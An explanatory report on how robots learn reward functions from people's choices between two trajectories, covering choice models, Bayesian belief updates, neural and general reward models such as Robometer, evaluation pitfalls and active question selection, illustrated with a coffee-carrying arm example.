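# Learning Robot Reward Functions from Comparisons of Two Trajectories, and Which Parts of a Trajectory Decide the Choice

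## Robot trajectories, reward functions and comparisons

Reward learning from comparisons is a method for teaching a robot what a person wants from it. The person watches two possible motions, says which is better, and repeats this with other pairs. A learning algorithm looks for a way of scoring motions that fits the answers, and the robot plans motions that score highly. The method is most useful for tasks that people can judge more easily than they can describe or perform.

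A robot arm might carry a mug of coffee from a counter to a table, past a person in a chair. It first lifts the mug, then passes the person, and finally sets the mug down. At every instant, the robot and its surroundings are in some state, which includes the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the mug and the person. In each state, the robot takes an action, such as sending a command to its motors. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, so following a policy produces a trajectory.

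A *reward function* gives each trajectory a score, and better trajectories score higher. Most reward functions for robots build on *features*, which are measurable properties of behaviour such as speed or distance to a person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate almost exactly this scene, an arm with a coffee cup near a person and a laptop. Four features matter in it: distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. Their reward function is a weighted sum:

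R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Each feature here is a total over all the states in the trajectory. The *reward weights* w₁, w₂ and so on set how much each feature counts and whether increasing it raises or lowers the reward.

This report uses a small invented example throughout. Suppose only two features count: the seconds the mug spends within half a metre of the person, weighted −2, and the seconds it spends tilted, weighted −1. Trajectory A takes the direct line and keeps the mug level, but it spends two seconds close to the person, so R(A) = −4. Trajectory B swings wide and never comes close, but it tilts the mug for one second during the lift and another while setting it down, so R(B) = −2. B is better under these weights.

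A weighted sum is easy to learn and read, but it can only express preferences that its features allow for. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A weighted sum would need several features to capture the ranking, such as the distance to each target, while a more flexible function could capture it with only the speed and angle of the shot.

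### Why people struggle to write rewards or demonstrate tasks

A designer can write a reward function by hand, but a simple formula that roughly captures the goal often produces a robot that scores well without doing what the designer meant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer would have to express "clean" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. In the coffee example, a designer who penalises spills and long paths but leaves out the person will get an arm that moves the mug smoothly past the person's face.

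Preferences also vary with the user, the object and the surroundings, which makes them hard to anticipate. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, tested this on grocery checkout tasks. They compared a planner with hand-coded preferences, a planner that considered only geometry, and their own system, which learned from user feedback. An expert had rated 1,300 trajectories, and the team measured how well each method's top three choices matched those ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On tasks such as moving a knife near a person, the hand-coded planner scored 0.31, barely above the geometry-only planner's 0.30, while the learning system averaged 0.80 over 20 rounds of feedback. The gap between the learning system and the hand-coded planner was widest on these tasks, where a bad motion could hurt someone.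 Hand-coding might have done better with more effort from the designer.

The other established approach is to show the robot what to do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from these demonstrations and relies on them being close to the best possible behaviour. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that they rarely are. This is partly because an arm with many joints is physically hard to control. The person demonstrating has to specify where the hand goes at each moment and how the rest of the arm bends to get it there, and has to coordinate these movements over time.

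People giving demonstrations also have limited attention. Merker and colleagues describe a user who teaches an arm to carry coffee and is careful around the laptop, but pays little attention to how close the arm comes to a person. An algorithm that assumes the user was equally careful about both will draw the wrong conclusion about distance to the person. Asking for more demonstrations means more work for a user who already found that feature difficult to convey.

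Even people who can demonstrate a task easily may not demonstrate what they want. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator and later brought them back as passengers. Each student experienced four driving styles: a defensive one, an aggressive one, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to keep people from recognising their own driving. On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. Yet on each task between 80 and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, although between 46 and 67% had failed to identify which style was theirs.

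The size of the effect is uncertain. The study was small, the simulator gave no sensation of motion, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one task, the students had driven so cautiously that their average choice as passengers was more aggressive than their own driving. The problem for learning from demonstrations remains, because a recording of how someone drives cannot show that they would like to be driven differently.

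### What a comparison offers, and what it costs

A *comparison* is a pair of trajectories shown to a person, together with the person's answer about which is better. The person only has to recognise the better behaviour, even if they could never perform either one themselves. They do not have to operate the arm or assign a score. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that people also find scoring difficult.

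*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices. Someone who gives a demonstration has in effect picked one trajectory out of all those they could have shown, while someone who answers a comparison has picked one out of two. A good demonstration therefore rules out many more candidate reward functions. However, demonstrations are riskier to interpret because the designer has to guess which alternatives the person was choosing among, whereas both alternatives in a comparison are known.

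The drawback of comparisons is that each answer provides little information, at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note. One bit is the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 candidate reward functions, and fewer if the robot could have predicted some of the answers. A demonstration, by contrast, supplies an action for every state along the way. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) also criticizes comparisons for making people watch two trajectories to provide that single bit.

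The information in an answer depends on how the two trajectories differ. With a weighted-sum reward and a perfectly reliable person, each comparison divides the space of possible weights in two, and the answer eliminates one side. Features that are the same in both trajectories do not affect this division. In a small grid world example from Jeon and colleagues, two paths reach the same goal and only one crosses a rug. The answer indicates whether the rug matters but gives no information about the value of reaching the goal. Similarly, if A and B both end with the mug on the table, comparing them cannot teach the robot that the mug should end up there.

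Comparisons remain in use despite their cost. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and find that human verdicts are expensive and sparse, but closer to the intended task than any other label. Developers therefore use them to train cheaper learned judges, which can score far more behaviour than people could watch.

### The standard choice model

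People do not always pick the option that they would, on reflection, consider better, and they make more mistakes when the options are close. A learning algorithm therefore needs a *choice model*, an assumed formula for the probability that a person picks A over B given a reward function. Nearly all work in this area starts from the same one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If both trajectories have the same reward, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being picked. As A's reward rises above B's, the probability that the person picks A approaches 100%, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the coffee example, B's reward is 2 higher than A's, so the formula predicts that the person will pick B about 88% of the time. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess,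 where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Some people answer more reliably than others, and some questions are easier. To allow for this, researchers multiply the difference in reward by a *rationality coefficient*, usually written β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

At β = 0 the person chooses at random. In the coffee example, they pick B about 73% of the time at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 3. This version is often called *Boltzmann-rational* choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) estimated an average β of 1.6 for ordinary comparisons of driving behaviour, based on a pilot with a few users. On the paper's reward scale, a person with this β would pick the better of two options that differ by one unit about 83% of the time. The estimate means little outside that scale, because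 doubling every reward weight and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. For this reason, Merker and colleagues cap the overall size of the weights.

The formula uses only the difference in reward between the two trajectories, so the answers can't show whether both were good or both were terrible. It also predicts almost no mistakes when the difference is large, but tired or distracted people still make them. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which keeps the predicted probability of either choice at or below 95%. Later experiments cast doubt on whether people judge trajectories by summed reward at all, but the formula is still the usual starting point, both for methods that track a probability for each possible set of weights and for those that fit a neural network.

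### Where the method came from

Jain and colleagues' system asked users for a slightly better trajectory rather than the best one. The robot ranked a set of candidate paths, and the user either clicked on the first one that was better than the top-ranked path or moved the arm by hand to correct one point of the path. The algorithm then shifted its weights towards the features of the improved path and away from those of the original. Five users trained a real two-armed robot this way on ten tasks, averaging about five corrections and five and a half minutes per task. Jeon and colleagues later observed that such an improvement amounts to a comparison, since the user has indicated that the new path is better than the old one. Sadigh and colleagues had the robot generate both options, as continuous trajectories in traffic with other moving cars, and choose them so that the user's answer would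 be informative.

Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to predict reward directly from what the simulated robot or game-playing program observed and did, without hand-designed features. They showed people clips of one to two seconds instead of whole trajectories, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer a question. With about an hour of feedback, the system learned behaviours such as a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. But this flexibility requires many comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues estimate that neural reward functions typically need tens of thousands, which is a lot to ask of the owner of a household robot.

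### One verdict on a whole path

Suppose the person in the chair cares only about keeping hot coffee away from their face. They watch A and B, and choose B because of two seconds in the middle of A, when the arm went by. Those two seconds are the *decisive part*, the part of the behaviour that determined the choice. The robot does not learn which part was decisive, because it receives only the person's choice between two complete paths, each of which also contains a lift and a set-down that the person barely noticed.

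The verdict fits very different reward functions equally well. Here are three sets of weights for the coffee example, with β = 1:

| Weight on seconds close to the person | Weight on seconds tilted | R(A) | R(B) | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 88% |
| −2 | −1 | −4 | −2 | 88% |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

The top row describes the person in the chair. The bottom row describes someone who does not mind the mug near their face and likes to see it tilt, and a robot that adopted those weights would spill the coffee. Another comparison, such as one between two paths that differ only in tilt, could show which row is correct. But the robot has to ask for it, and it cannot tell from the first answer that tilt did not affect the choice.

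Adding up features over a trajectory also discards the order of events. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats people as indifferent to when something happens within a clip. In such a sum, a second of tilt over the counter counts the same as a second of tilt over the person's lap, unless some other feature distinguishes the two moments. Jain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by cutting each trajectory into three parts in time and computing features for each part separately, reasoning that different stages of a task have different requirements. Their robot could therefore learn to be more careful at one stage than at another. However, this gave it more weights to learn (nine features of the arm's posture became 27), and cuts at fixed thirds of the path may not fall where the arm reaches the person.

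Shorter clips make it easier to find which part of a trajectory decided the choice, but only if they include the moment that matters. A person shown a two-second clip of the lift would see nothing to object to, but would still have to answer on some basis.

Papers in this literature use "segment" both for the stretch of behaviour that a person sees and for the part of it that mattered. This report calls what the person sees a *clip*, and calls the portion of the clip or trajectory that produced the answer the *decisive part*. The two are the same only when the whole clip mattered. Jeon and colleagues treat pointing to a stretch of a trajectory as a separate kind of feedback, which they call *credit assignment*. The person chooses among all the stretches of a given length within one trajectory, which an ordinary comparison does not allow.

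## How answers are turned into a reward function

There are two main ways to turn a person's answers into a reward function. If the person will answer only a few dozen questions, researchers usually assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and work out which weights are plausible given the answers. If researchers can collect hundreds or thousands of answers, they can train a neural network to score behaviour without hand-designed features. In both cases, they look for a reward function under which the person's answers would have been likely.

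### Updating a belief about the weights

A handful of answers never settles the weights completely. The robot therefore keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights. Before the first question, it usually gives all of them the same probability. After each answer, the robot updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer, if the weights are w)

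The last term comes from the choice model. The sign ∝ means the robot then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the coffee-carrying arm shows a new pair of paths, A and B. Path A is a detour with a length of 2 and a closeness to the person of 1. Path B is more direct, with a length of 1 and a closeness of 2. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the weights on length and closeness can only be "cautious" (−1, −3) or "hasty" (−3, −1), and that the robot initially assigns each pair of weights a probability of 1/2.

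| | Cautious weights | Hasty weights |
|---|---|---|
| R(A) | −5 | −7 |
| R(B) | −7 | −5 |
| Probability of choosing A (β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Belief before any answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after one choice of A | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Belief after a second such choice | 0.98 | 0.02 |

When the person chooses A, the robot multiplies each old belief by the probability of that answer. This gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the cautious weights and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for the hasty ones. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives new beliefs of 0.88 and 0.12. A second answer of the same kind raises the belief in the cautious weights to 0.98, while the opposite answer would return it to 0.5. A mistaken answer therefore slows the robot's learning but does not permanently rule out the right weights.

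Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each answer depends only on the person's weights and the question asked. If the robot showed the same two paths twice, the person would probably repeat their answer, and counting it as new evidence would make the robot overconfident. The second answer in the example should therefore come from a different pair of paths with the same trade-off.

Real weights can take any value, so the robot cannot list them all. Even with five features and only 100 possible values for each weight, there would be ten billion combinations. Researchers instead represent the belief by samples, in which more probable weights appear more often. A common way to draw them is the Metropolis algorithm, which starts from one set of weights and proposes a small random change. If the new weights are more probable given the answers so far, the algorithm moves to them. If they are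 less probable, it sometimes moves anyway, with a chance equal to their probability divided by that of the current weights. Over many steps, it visits each region roughly in proportion to the region's probability. The robot can then average the samples to get a single set of weights to plan with. The spread of the samples shows what the robot has yet to learn, which helps it choose the next question.

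### Learning how people want a car to drive

Sadigh and colleagues applied this method to driving. Each question showed two short trajectories for a car on a road with one other vehicle. Both trajectories started from the same position, and the other vehicle behaved identically in both, so they differed only in how the person's car responded. The reward had five features: closeness to the edges of the road, staying within a lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the direction of the road, and closeness to the other vehicle. The last feature used an elongated zone around the other vehicle, so the same gap counted as closer ahead or behind than to the side.

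The researchers used a simplified version of the update to make sampling faster. Weights that agree with an answer keep their probability, while weights that disagree lose more of it the higher they scored the rejected trajectory above the chosen one. In the coffee example, one choice of A would shrink the probability of the hasty weights to about 14% of its earlier value and leave that of the cautious weights unchanged. Rescaling then gives the same 0.88 and 0.12 as the full update, though the two versions don't always match this closely. The simplified update also keeps the belief to a single peak, which makes it easier to sample from.

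The team first tested the method on simulated people whose weights they had chosen. After 200 questions, the belief had settled close to the true weights for all five features. They then ran a study with real people, who answered ten questions each. The belief started from a reference distribution, which each participant's answers then personalised. Participants then rated driving based on their learned weights, a slightly altered version, and a heavily altered version. They preferred the driving based on the learned weights.

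This shows that people could use the system to arrive at driving they found reasonable, but not that the system could distinguish one person's preferences from another's, because most participants ended up with very similar weights. The researchers attributed this similarity to their features and simulator, though the shared starting point and the small number of answers may also have contributed. A later study, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), collected more answers, with ten users each answering 150 questions about driving and another 150 about a robot that tosses an object into baskets. The learned driving preferences fell into two groups, and two of the users seemed to weigh collision avoidance slightly differently, in a way that could lead to more aggressive driving. In the tossing task, the learned behaviour varied with the basket each user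 wanted to hit.

### Starting from a demonstration

If the robot begins by treating all weights as equally likely, its first questions go towards finding out roughly what the person wants, such as whether the arm should reach for the goal at all. A demonstration can convey this at once, even a clumsy one. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built a system called DemPref around this idea. The person first demonstrates the task, and the robot turns the demonstration into a starting belief:

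starting belief in w ∝ exp(β × R(demonstration))

Weights that give the demonstration a higher reward become more probable. The coefficient β represents how well the person is assumed to demonstrate. If someone demonstrated the detour from the coffee example and β were 0.2, the belief in the cautious weights would rise only from 0.50 to 0.60. The robot then refines the belief with comparisons, using the same update as before.

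In simulation, Palan and colleagues measured how close the robot's belief came to the true weights after one demonstration and ten comparisons. Without the demonstration, the robot needed 30 comparisons to get equally close in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a task where an arm reached for a goal. Three demonstrations worked better than one for landing and in the early stages of driving, but worse for the arm. The researchers attributed the arm result to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for an arm and several poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

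The team also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in each comparison. The person ranked it against two new trajectories, and the top-ranked trajectory took the demonstration's place in the next comparison. This guaranteed that at least one option was reasonable, and it helped most when the original demonstration was poor. A ranking also contains more information than a single choice. In a separate simulation, the robot learned as much from rankings of three options as from choices of the best of five.

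Fifteen people trained a real robot arm with seven joints to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, while staying low over the table. Each participant trained it in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They gave the demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, which many found difficult. Afterwards, they watched the arm perform the task in a rearranged scene. They judged that it did better after the combined training, and they preferred that system for future use, both by statistically significant margins. According to Stanford News (2019), about 80% of people preferred the behaviour of the robot trained with the combined system.

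The robot trained only on demonstrations did surprisingly badly, and often did not reach for the goal. It had learned too large a penalty for being near the obstacle. This did no harm in the training scene, but in one of the test scenes the obstacle stood closer to the robot, and the penalty for passing it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. Palan and colleagues expected better features and more varied training scenes to reduce the problem. The result is therefore weaker evidence about demonstrations in general than about demonstrations collected in a single scene by people who struggled with the controls.

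Participants did not find the combined system easier to use, even though they had to demonstrate only once. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. One found it hard to work out what a comparison was about and wanted the system to point out, for instance, which trajectory avoided the obstacle better.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, extended DemPref and examined whether demonstrations should come first. They proved that, under the assumed model of how people demonstrate, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with comparisons. A demonstration is equally useful whenever it arrives, because the robot has no influence on it. But the robot chooses the comparisons, and it can choose better ones after seeing a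 demonstration. In simulations of four tasks, with one demonstration and up to 15 comparisons, starting with the demonstration consistently produced estimates closer to the true weights. The advantage was small, and the simulated demonstrations contained no human errors.

The extended version also lets people answer that two trajectories are "about equal". It adds a number δ to the choice model for the smallest difference that people notice:

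P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

The formula for choosing B is the same with A and B swapped, and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. With δ = 1, the model predicts "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are identical and 22% of the time when they differ by 2. In simulation, adding this option reduced the number of wrong answers because the simulated people no longer had to guess between trajectories they could barely tell apart.

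### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum can only reward having more of a feature or having less of it, so it cannot favour a moderate amount. In the mini-golf task, the best shot under a weighted sum of speed and angle therefore always lay near a corner of the robot's range, and the robot could never learn to aim for a target in the middle.

*Gaussian processes* remove this restriction. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, and using one here means assuming that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. A standard formula for the similarity of two trajectories is exp(−θ × d²), where d is the distance between their features and θ controls how quickly similarity falls as d grows. If a person prefers a medium-speed shot to a fast one, the estimated reward rises for shots close to the medium one and falls for shots close to the fast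 one. Shots that resemble neither change little, and their estimated rewards remain uncertain.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, showed how to fit such a model to comparisons. Their choice model uses the bell curve instead of the Bradley-Terry formula, but works similarly. After each answer, the exact belief is no longer a Gaussian process, so they replace it with the Gaussian process that fits best around its most probable function. They also fix the reward of one arbitrary trajectory at zero, because comparisons only reveal differences in reward.

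Ten people taught a real robot arm to play mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores from 2 to 9 to the eight targets, and the robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations. The study compared a Gaussian process with carefully chosen questions, a Gaussian process with random questions, and a weighted sum with carefully chosen questions. Each method learned from 15 answers per person. The researchers then checked how well it predicted the person's answers to five more questions, and asked the person to rate the shot with the highest learned reward from 1 to 9.

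| Method | New answers predicted correctly | Average rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. The researchers had picked a task that a weighted sum could not solve, which favored the Gaussian process. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster at first, and the Gaussian process caught up later. Gaussian processes also become slow to compute with many features, so someone still has to pick a small set of useful ones.

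### Training a neural network on the answers

The other main approach is the one that Christiano and colleagues took, in which a neural network predicts the reward directly. It does so for each step, and adding up the predictions over a clip gives the clip's reward, which goes into the choice model as before. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*:

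loss = −log P(the answer the person gave)

Suppose the network's predicted rewards add up to 1 for the first clip and 0 for the second. The choice model then gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training changes the network only a little in the first case and more in the second. In either case, the loss pushes the predicted reward up for every step of the chosen clip and down for every step of the rejected one, by the same amount for each step. The network therefore has to learn any differences between steps from many comparisons.

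A network trained this way gives a single best guess about the reward, not a probability distribution over possible rewards. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained several networks, each on a different random sample of the answers, and used the disagreement among their predictions as a rough estimate of uncertainty. They used the average of the predictions as the reward.

The robot's policy is then trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which the robot tries different behaviours and shifts towards those that earn more predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward network at the same time. The policy produced new behaviour, people compared clips of it, the network learned from their answers, and the policy trained on the updated reward. With 700 answers from people, this method did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on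 most of the simulated robot tasks they tested.

Continuing to ask questions as the policy changed was important. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy later reached situations that nobody had judged, and the network's predictions for these could be badly wrong. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

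*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses a reward function that combines hand-coded features with features learned by a neural network. Fifteen licensed drivers compared simulated driving trajectories, and the network learned its features from their first 70 answers. The aim was to capture preferences the designers had not thought of while keeping the features they already knew to be important.

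### One reward model for many robots

The systems described so far start again with each new task, so people have to answer a new set of questions each time. By 2026, researchers were training general reward models that can evaluate videos of tasks and robots that were not in their training data. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, Robometer, on comparisons of trajectories. It takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and estimates how far the task has progressed at each moment. It can also predict which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better.

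Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL, a *vision-language model*, which is trained on both images and text. Liang and colleagues used a version with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it further on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robots, along with videos of people doing similar tasks, and deliberately included many failed attempts. Earlier models made little use of failures because they learned from progress labels. In a successful demonstration, the labels can rise from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, but it is unclear how much progress a robot has made when it picks up a cup and then drops it. A comparison avoids this question because it only requires knowing that the failed attempt was worse than a successful one.

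No person answered these comparisons. Liang and colleagues generated them automatically in three ways:

- They paired a better attempt at a task with a worse one, such as a successful demonstration with a failure.
- They paired videos of two different tasks and gave the instruction for only one of them, so the video that matched the instruction won.
- They took a successful demonstration and played part of it backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work. The original won.

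Every video was reduced to eight frames to keep the model from judging a video's quality by its length. Training combined the comparisons with progress labels for the successful demonstrations and a prediction of whether the task was complete.

Liang and colleagues tested how well Robometer ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They used 976 new trajectories from three universities and labs, recorded with six kinds of robots or human hands, three of which were missing from the training data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance and −1 is completely reversed, Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean ordering about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The best earlier model, RoboReward, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so much of the improvement came from the larger dataset.

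Robometer's rewards were also useful for training robots. In one experiment, an existing robot policy's success rate on a task rose from 20% to 85% after up to 45 minutes of practice with rewards from Robometer, compared with 55% after practice with rewards from RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, and the policy learned to repeat the mistake. Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

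Robometer was the best of five methods at detecting failures in 100 new trajectories, with an average score of 0.81 out of 1, but it scored only 0.58 on folding a towel, where failures are subtle. It can miss failures that are rare in its training data. It processes only a few frames at a time, so it may not account for important events in a long task. It also has no touch data, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object slips. Liang and colleagues note that they did not train it to recognise dangerous states.

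The last of these gaps matters for the coffee example because Robometer learned what counts as completing an instruction, and its training comparisons contain no one's opinion about how an arm should behave around people. If the mug arrives upright on the table, the attempt is likely to score well even if the mug passed close to someone's face. A robot could learn the task from a model like this, but it would still need answers from the person in the chair to learn how they want it done.

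### Vision-language models as judges

Researchers have also used vision-language models instead of people to answer the questions. Liang and colleagues cite two such systems, in which a general-purpose model compares individual camera images and a reward network for a single task learns from its choices. This takes much less human effort, but the reward can only be as good as the model's judgement.

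Other systems skip the comparisons and prompt the model for a score. One method that Liang and colleagues tested gives GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, a video's frames in random order and prompts it to estimate how far the task has progressed in each. Another prompts a version of Qwen3-VL to judge whether the robot completed the task, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. On the ranking test where Robometer scored 0.64, these methods scored 0.19 and 0.13. GPT-5 mini was also unreliable at detecting failures, scoring 0.89 when the robot had to move a computer mouse but 0 when it had to pull out a tissue.

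Too little training on robot videos does not seem to fully explain the low scores. Liang and colleagues trained the plain Qwen3-VL model on a dataset of about 11,000 robot successes and failures, and its ranking score on that dataset was still only about 0.1. Robometer scored 0.44 there without extra training and about 0.8 with it. However, the two prompting methods scored one video at a time, and a model may do better when it sees two videos side by side. Both methods also used small models, and much stronger ones have since been released.

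Even a better model would need someone to provide information about a particular person's preferences. Without it, the model could detect that the mug reached the table and might predict that most people dislike hot coffee near their face, but it could not infer that this person minds a tilted mug more than a slow delivery.

### Measuring whether the learned reward is right

With simulated people, researchers can check a learned reward directly, because they chose the true weights themselves. Sadigh and colleagues and both DemPref papers used the *cosine similarity* between the true and learned weights, averaged over the belief. It measures whether two sets of weights point in the same direction, regardless of their overall size. It is 1 if the proportions are identical and averages 0 for a robot that has learned nothing. An important mistake is possible even when the similarity is fairly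 high. The cautious and hasty weights in the coffee example have a similarity of 0.6, but they disagree about which path is better. The measure can't be used with real people, because nobody knows their true weights.

With real people, researchers usually test the learned reward by holding back some of their answers and checking how many it predicts. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* used the same 75 held-out questions for every driver. This made the results comparable even though each driver had seen different training questions, which the system chose based on earlier answers. Even a perfect reward function would not score 100%, because people are inconsistent. If someone picks the better option 88% of the time, the true reward can predict only about 88% of their answers.

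The third approach is to let the robot act on the learned reward and see whether people like the result. Their ratings can differ greatly even when accuracy on held-out answers is the same. In the mini-golf study, the weighted sum and the Gaussian process with random questions both predicted 62% of new answers correctly, but people rated their best shots 3.4 and 5.1, respectively. With ten participants, the gap could partly be chance, and Bıyık and colleagues did not report a test for it. Another plausible reason is that the weighted sum can get many comparisons right without being able to hit the right target. For example, it may correctly predict that a person prefers shots to the left over shots to the right even if it can never aim at the middle.

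Accuracy is an average over the test questions, but a robot acts on the one trajectory that scores highest. Suppose that in 90 out of 100 test questions for the coffee-carrying arm, both paths stay well away from the person, and the person picks the shorter one. A reward function that only measures length gets all 90 right. If it also gets half of the other ten right by luck, its accuracy is 95%. The robot then takes the shortest path it can find, which goes right past the person's face. Planning will tend to find such errors because it searches for high rewards, including those that are much too high. Held-out questions from the same source as the training questions may never include such a trajectory.

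The choice of test trajectories therefore matters a lot. Bıyık and colleagues noticed that random actions mostly produce dull behaviour, such as a car shuffling back and forth or a robot missing its target. In their simulations, they picked test trajectories that differed clearly from each other, so that dull ones would not dominate the score.

Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with checking whether predicted progress rises steadily during a successful video, a measure that many general reward models rely on. A version of Robometer trained without any comparisons scored 0.93 out of 1 on this measure, compared with 0.94 for the full model. But it scored only 0.31 at ranking good and bad attempts, compared with 0.64 for the full model. A model can do well on successful videos just by predicting more progress as time passes, but it will then also reward a robot more the longer a failed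 attempt lasts. In a smaller simulated version of the experiment, the model with the better ranking score also trained robots faster.

Watching the behaviour that a reward function produces is the most direct way to test it, but it takes the most work, because the robot has to be trained or has to plan with each reward function while people watch what it does. Even if the reward is right, the robot can behave badly because of the planner or the training. A good result holds only for the scenes that people saw, so Palan and colleagues rearranged the obstacle and the goal before asking anyone to judge.

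## Choosing which two trajectories to show

How much a robot learns from a few dozen answers depends on which trajectories it shows. In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses each question based on the answers so far.

Comparisons of random pairs often provide little useful information. Suppose the coffee-carrying arm must choose between the cautious weights (−1 for length, −3 for closeness) and the hasty ones (−3 and −1). If one path is both longer and closer to the person than the other, the person will almost certainly reject it under either set of weights, so the answer doesn't help the robot choose between them. Other random pairs might be so alike that the person has to guess. Random questions also tend to repeat each other, which Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, blamed for slow learning in their simulations. In *Active Query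 Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), actively chosen questions consistently beat random ones at tuning the controller that keeps a wheeled robot on its path.

Most active methods for learning reward weights repeat the same four steps:

1. Draw a sample of plausible weights from the current belief.
2. Use the sample to score many candidate pairs by how much an answer is likely to reveal.
3. Show the person the pair with the highest score.
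4. Update the belief with Bayes' rule.

This loop plans only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions would take far too much computation. The designer's main remaining choice is how to score the pairs.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues scored pairs by *volume removal*. When the robot updates its belief after an answer, the probabilities add up to less than 1 before rescaling, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed. The robot cannot know the answer in advance, so it averages over both possibilities:

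expected volume removed = P(A) × (1 − P(A)) + P(B) × (1 − P(B))

P(A) and P(B) are the robot's overall predictions, averaged over all the weights it considers plausible. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the robot thinks both answers are equally likely. (The original version used the smaller of the two possible removals instead of their average, but it peaks at the same point.)

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that this score has a serious flaw. Two identical trajectories get the maximum score because the person picks each half the time, even though the answer is worthless. The table shows this for the coffee example, with the cautious and hasty weights equally likely at the start. The last column gives an alternative score, information gain.

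| Pair | Chance of choosing A, cautious weights | Chance of choosing A, hasty weights | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is longer and closer than B | 2% | 2% | 0.04 | 0 bits |
| A and B are identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A is a detour, B is direct | 88% | 12% | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| A is a longer detour, B passes even closer | 98% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.87 bits |

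Volume removal correctly rejects the first pair but does not distinguish between the other three. It still worked well in earlier studies, which Bıyık and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of finding the best-scoring pair. The search algorithms usually got stuck on a more useful pair before they reached one with two identical trajectories.

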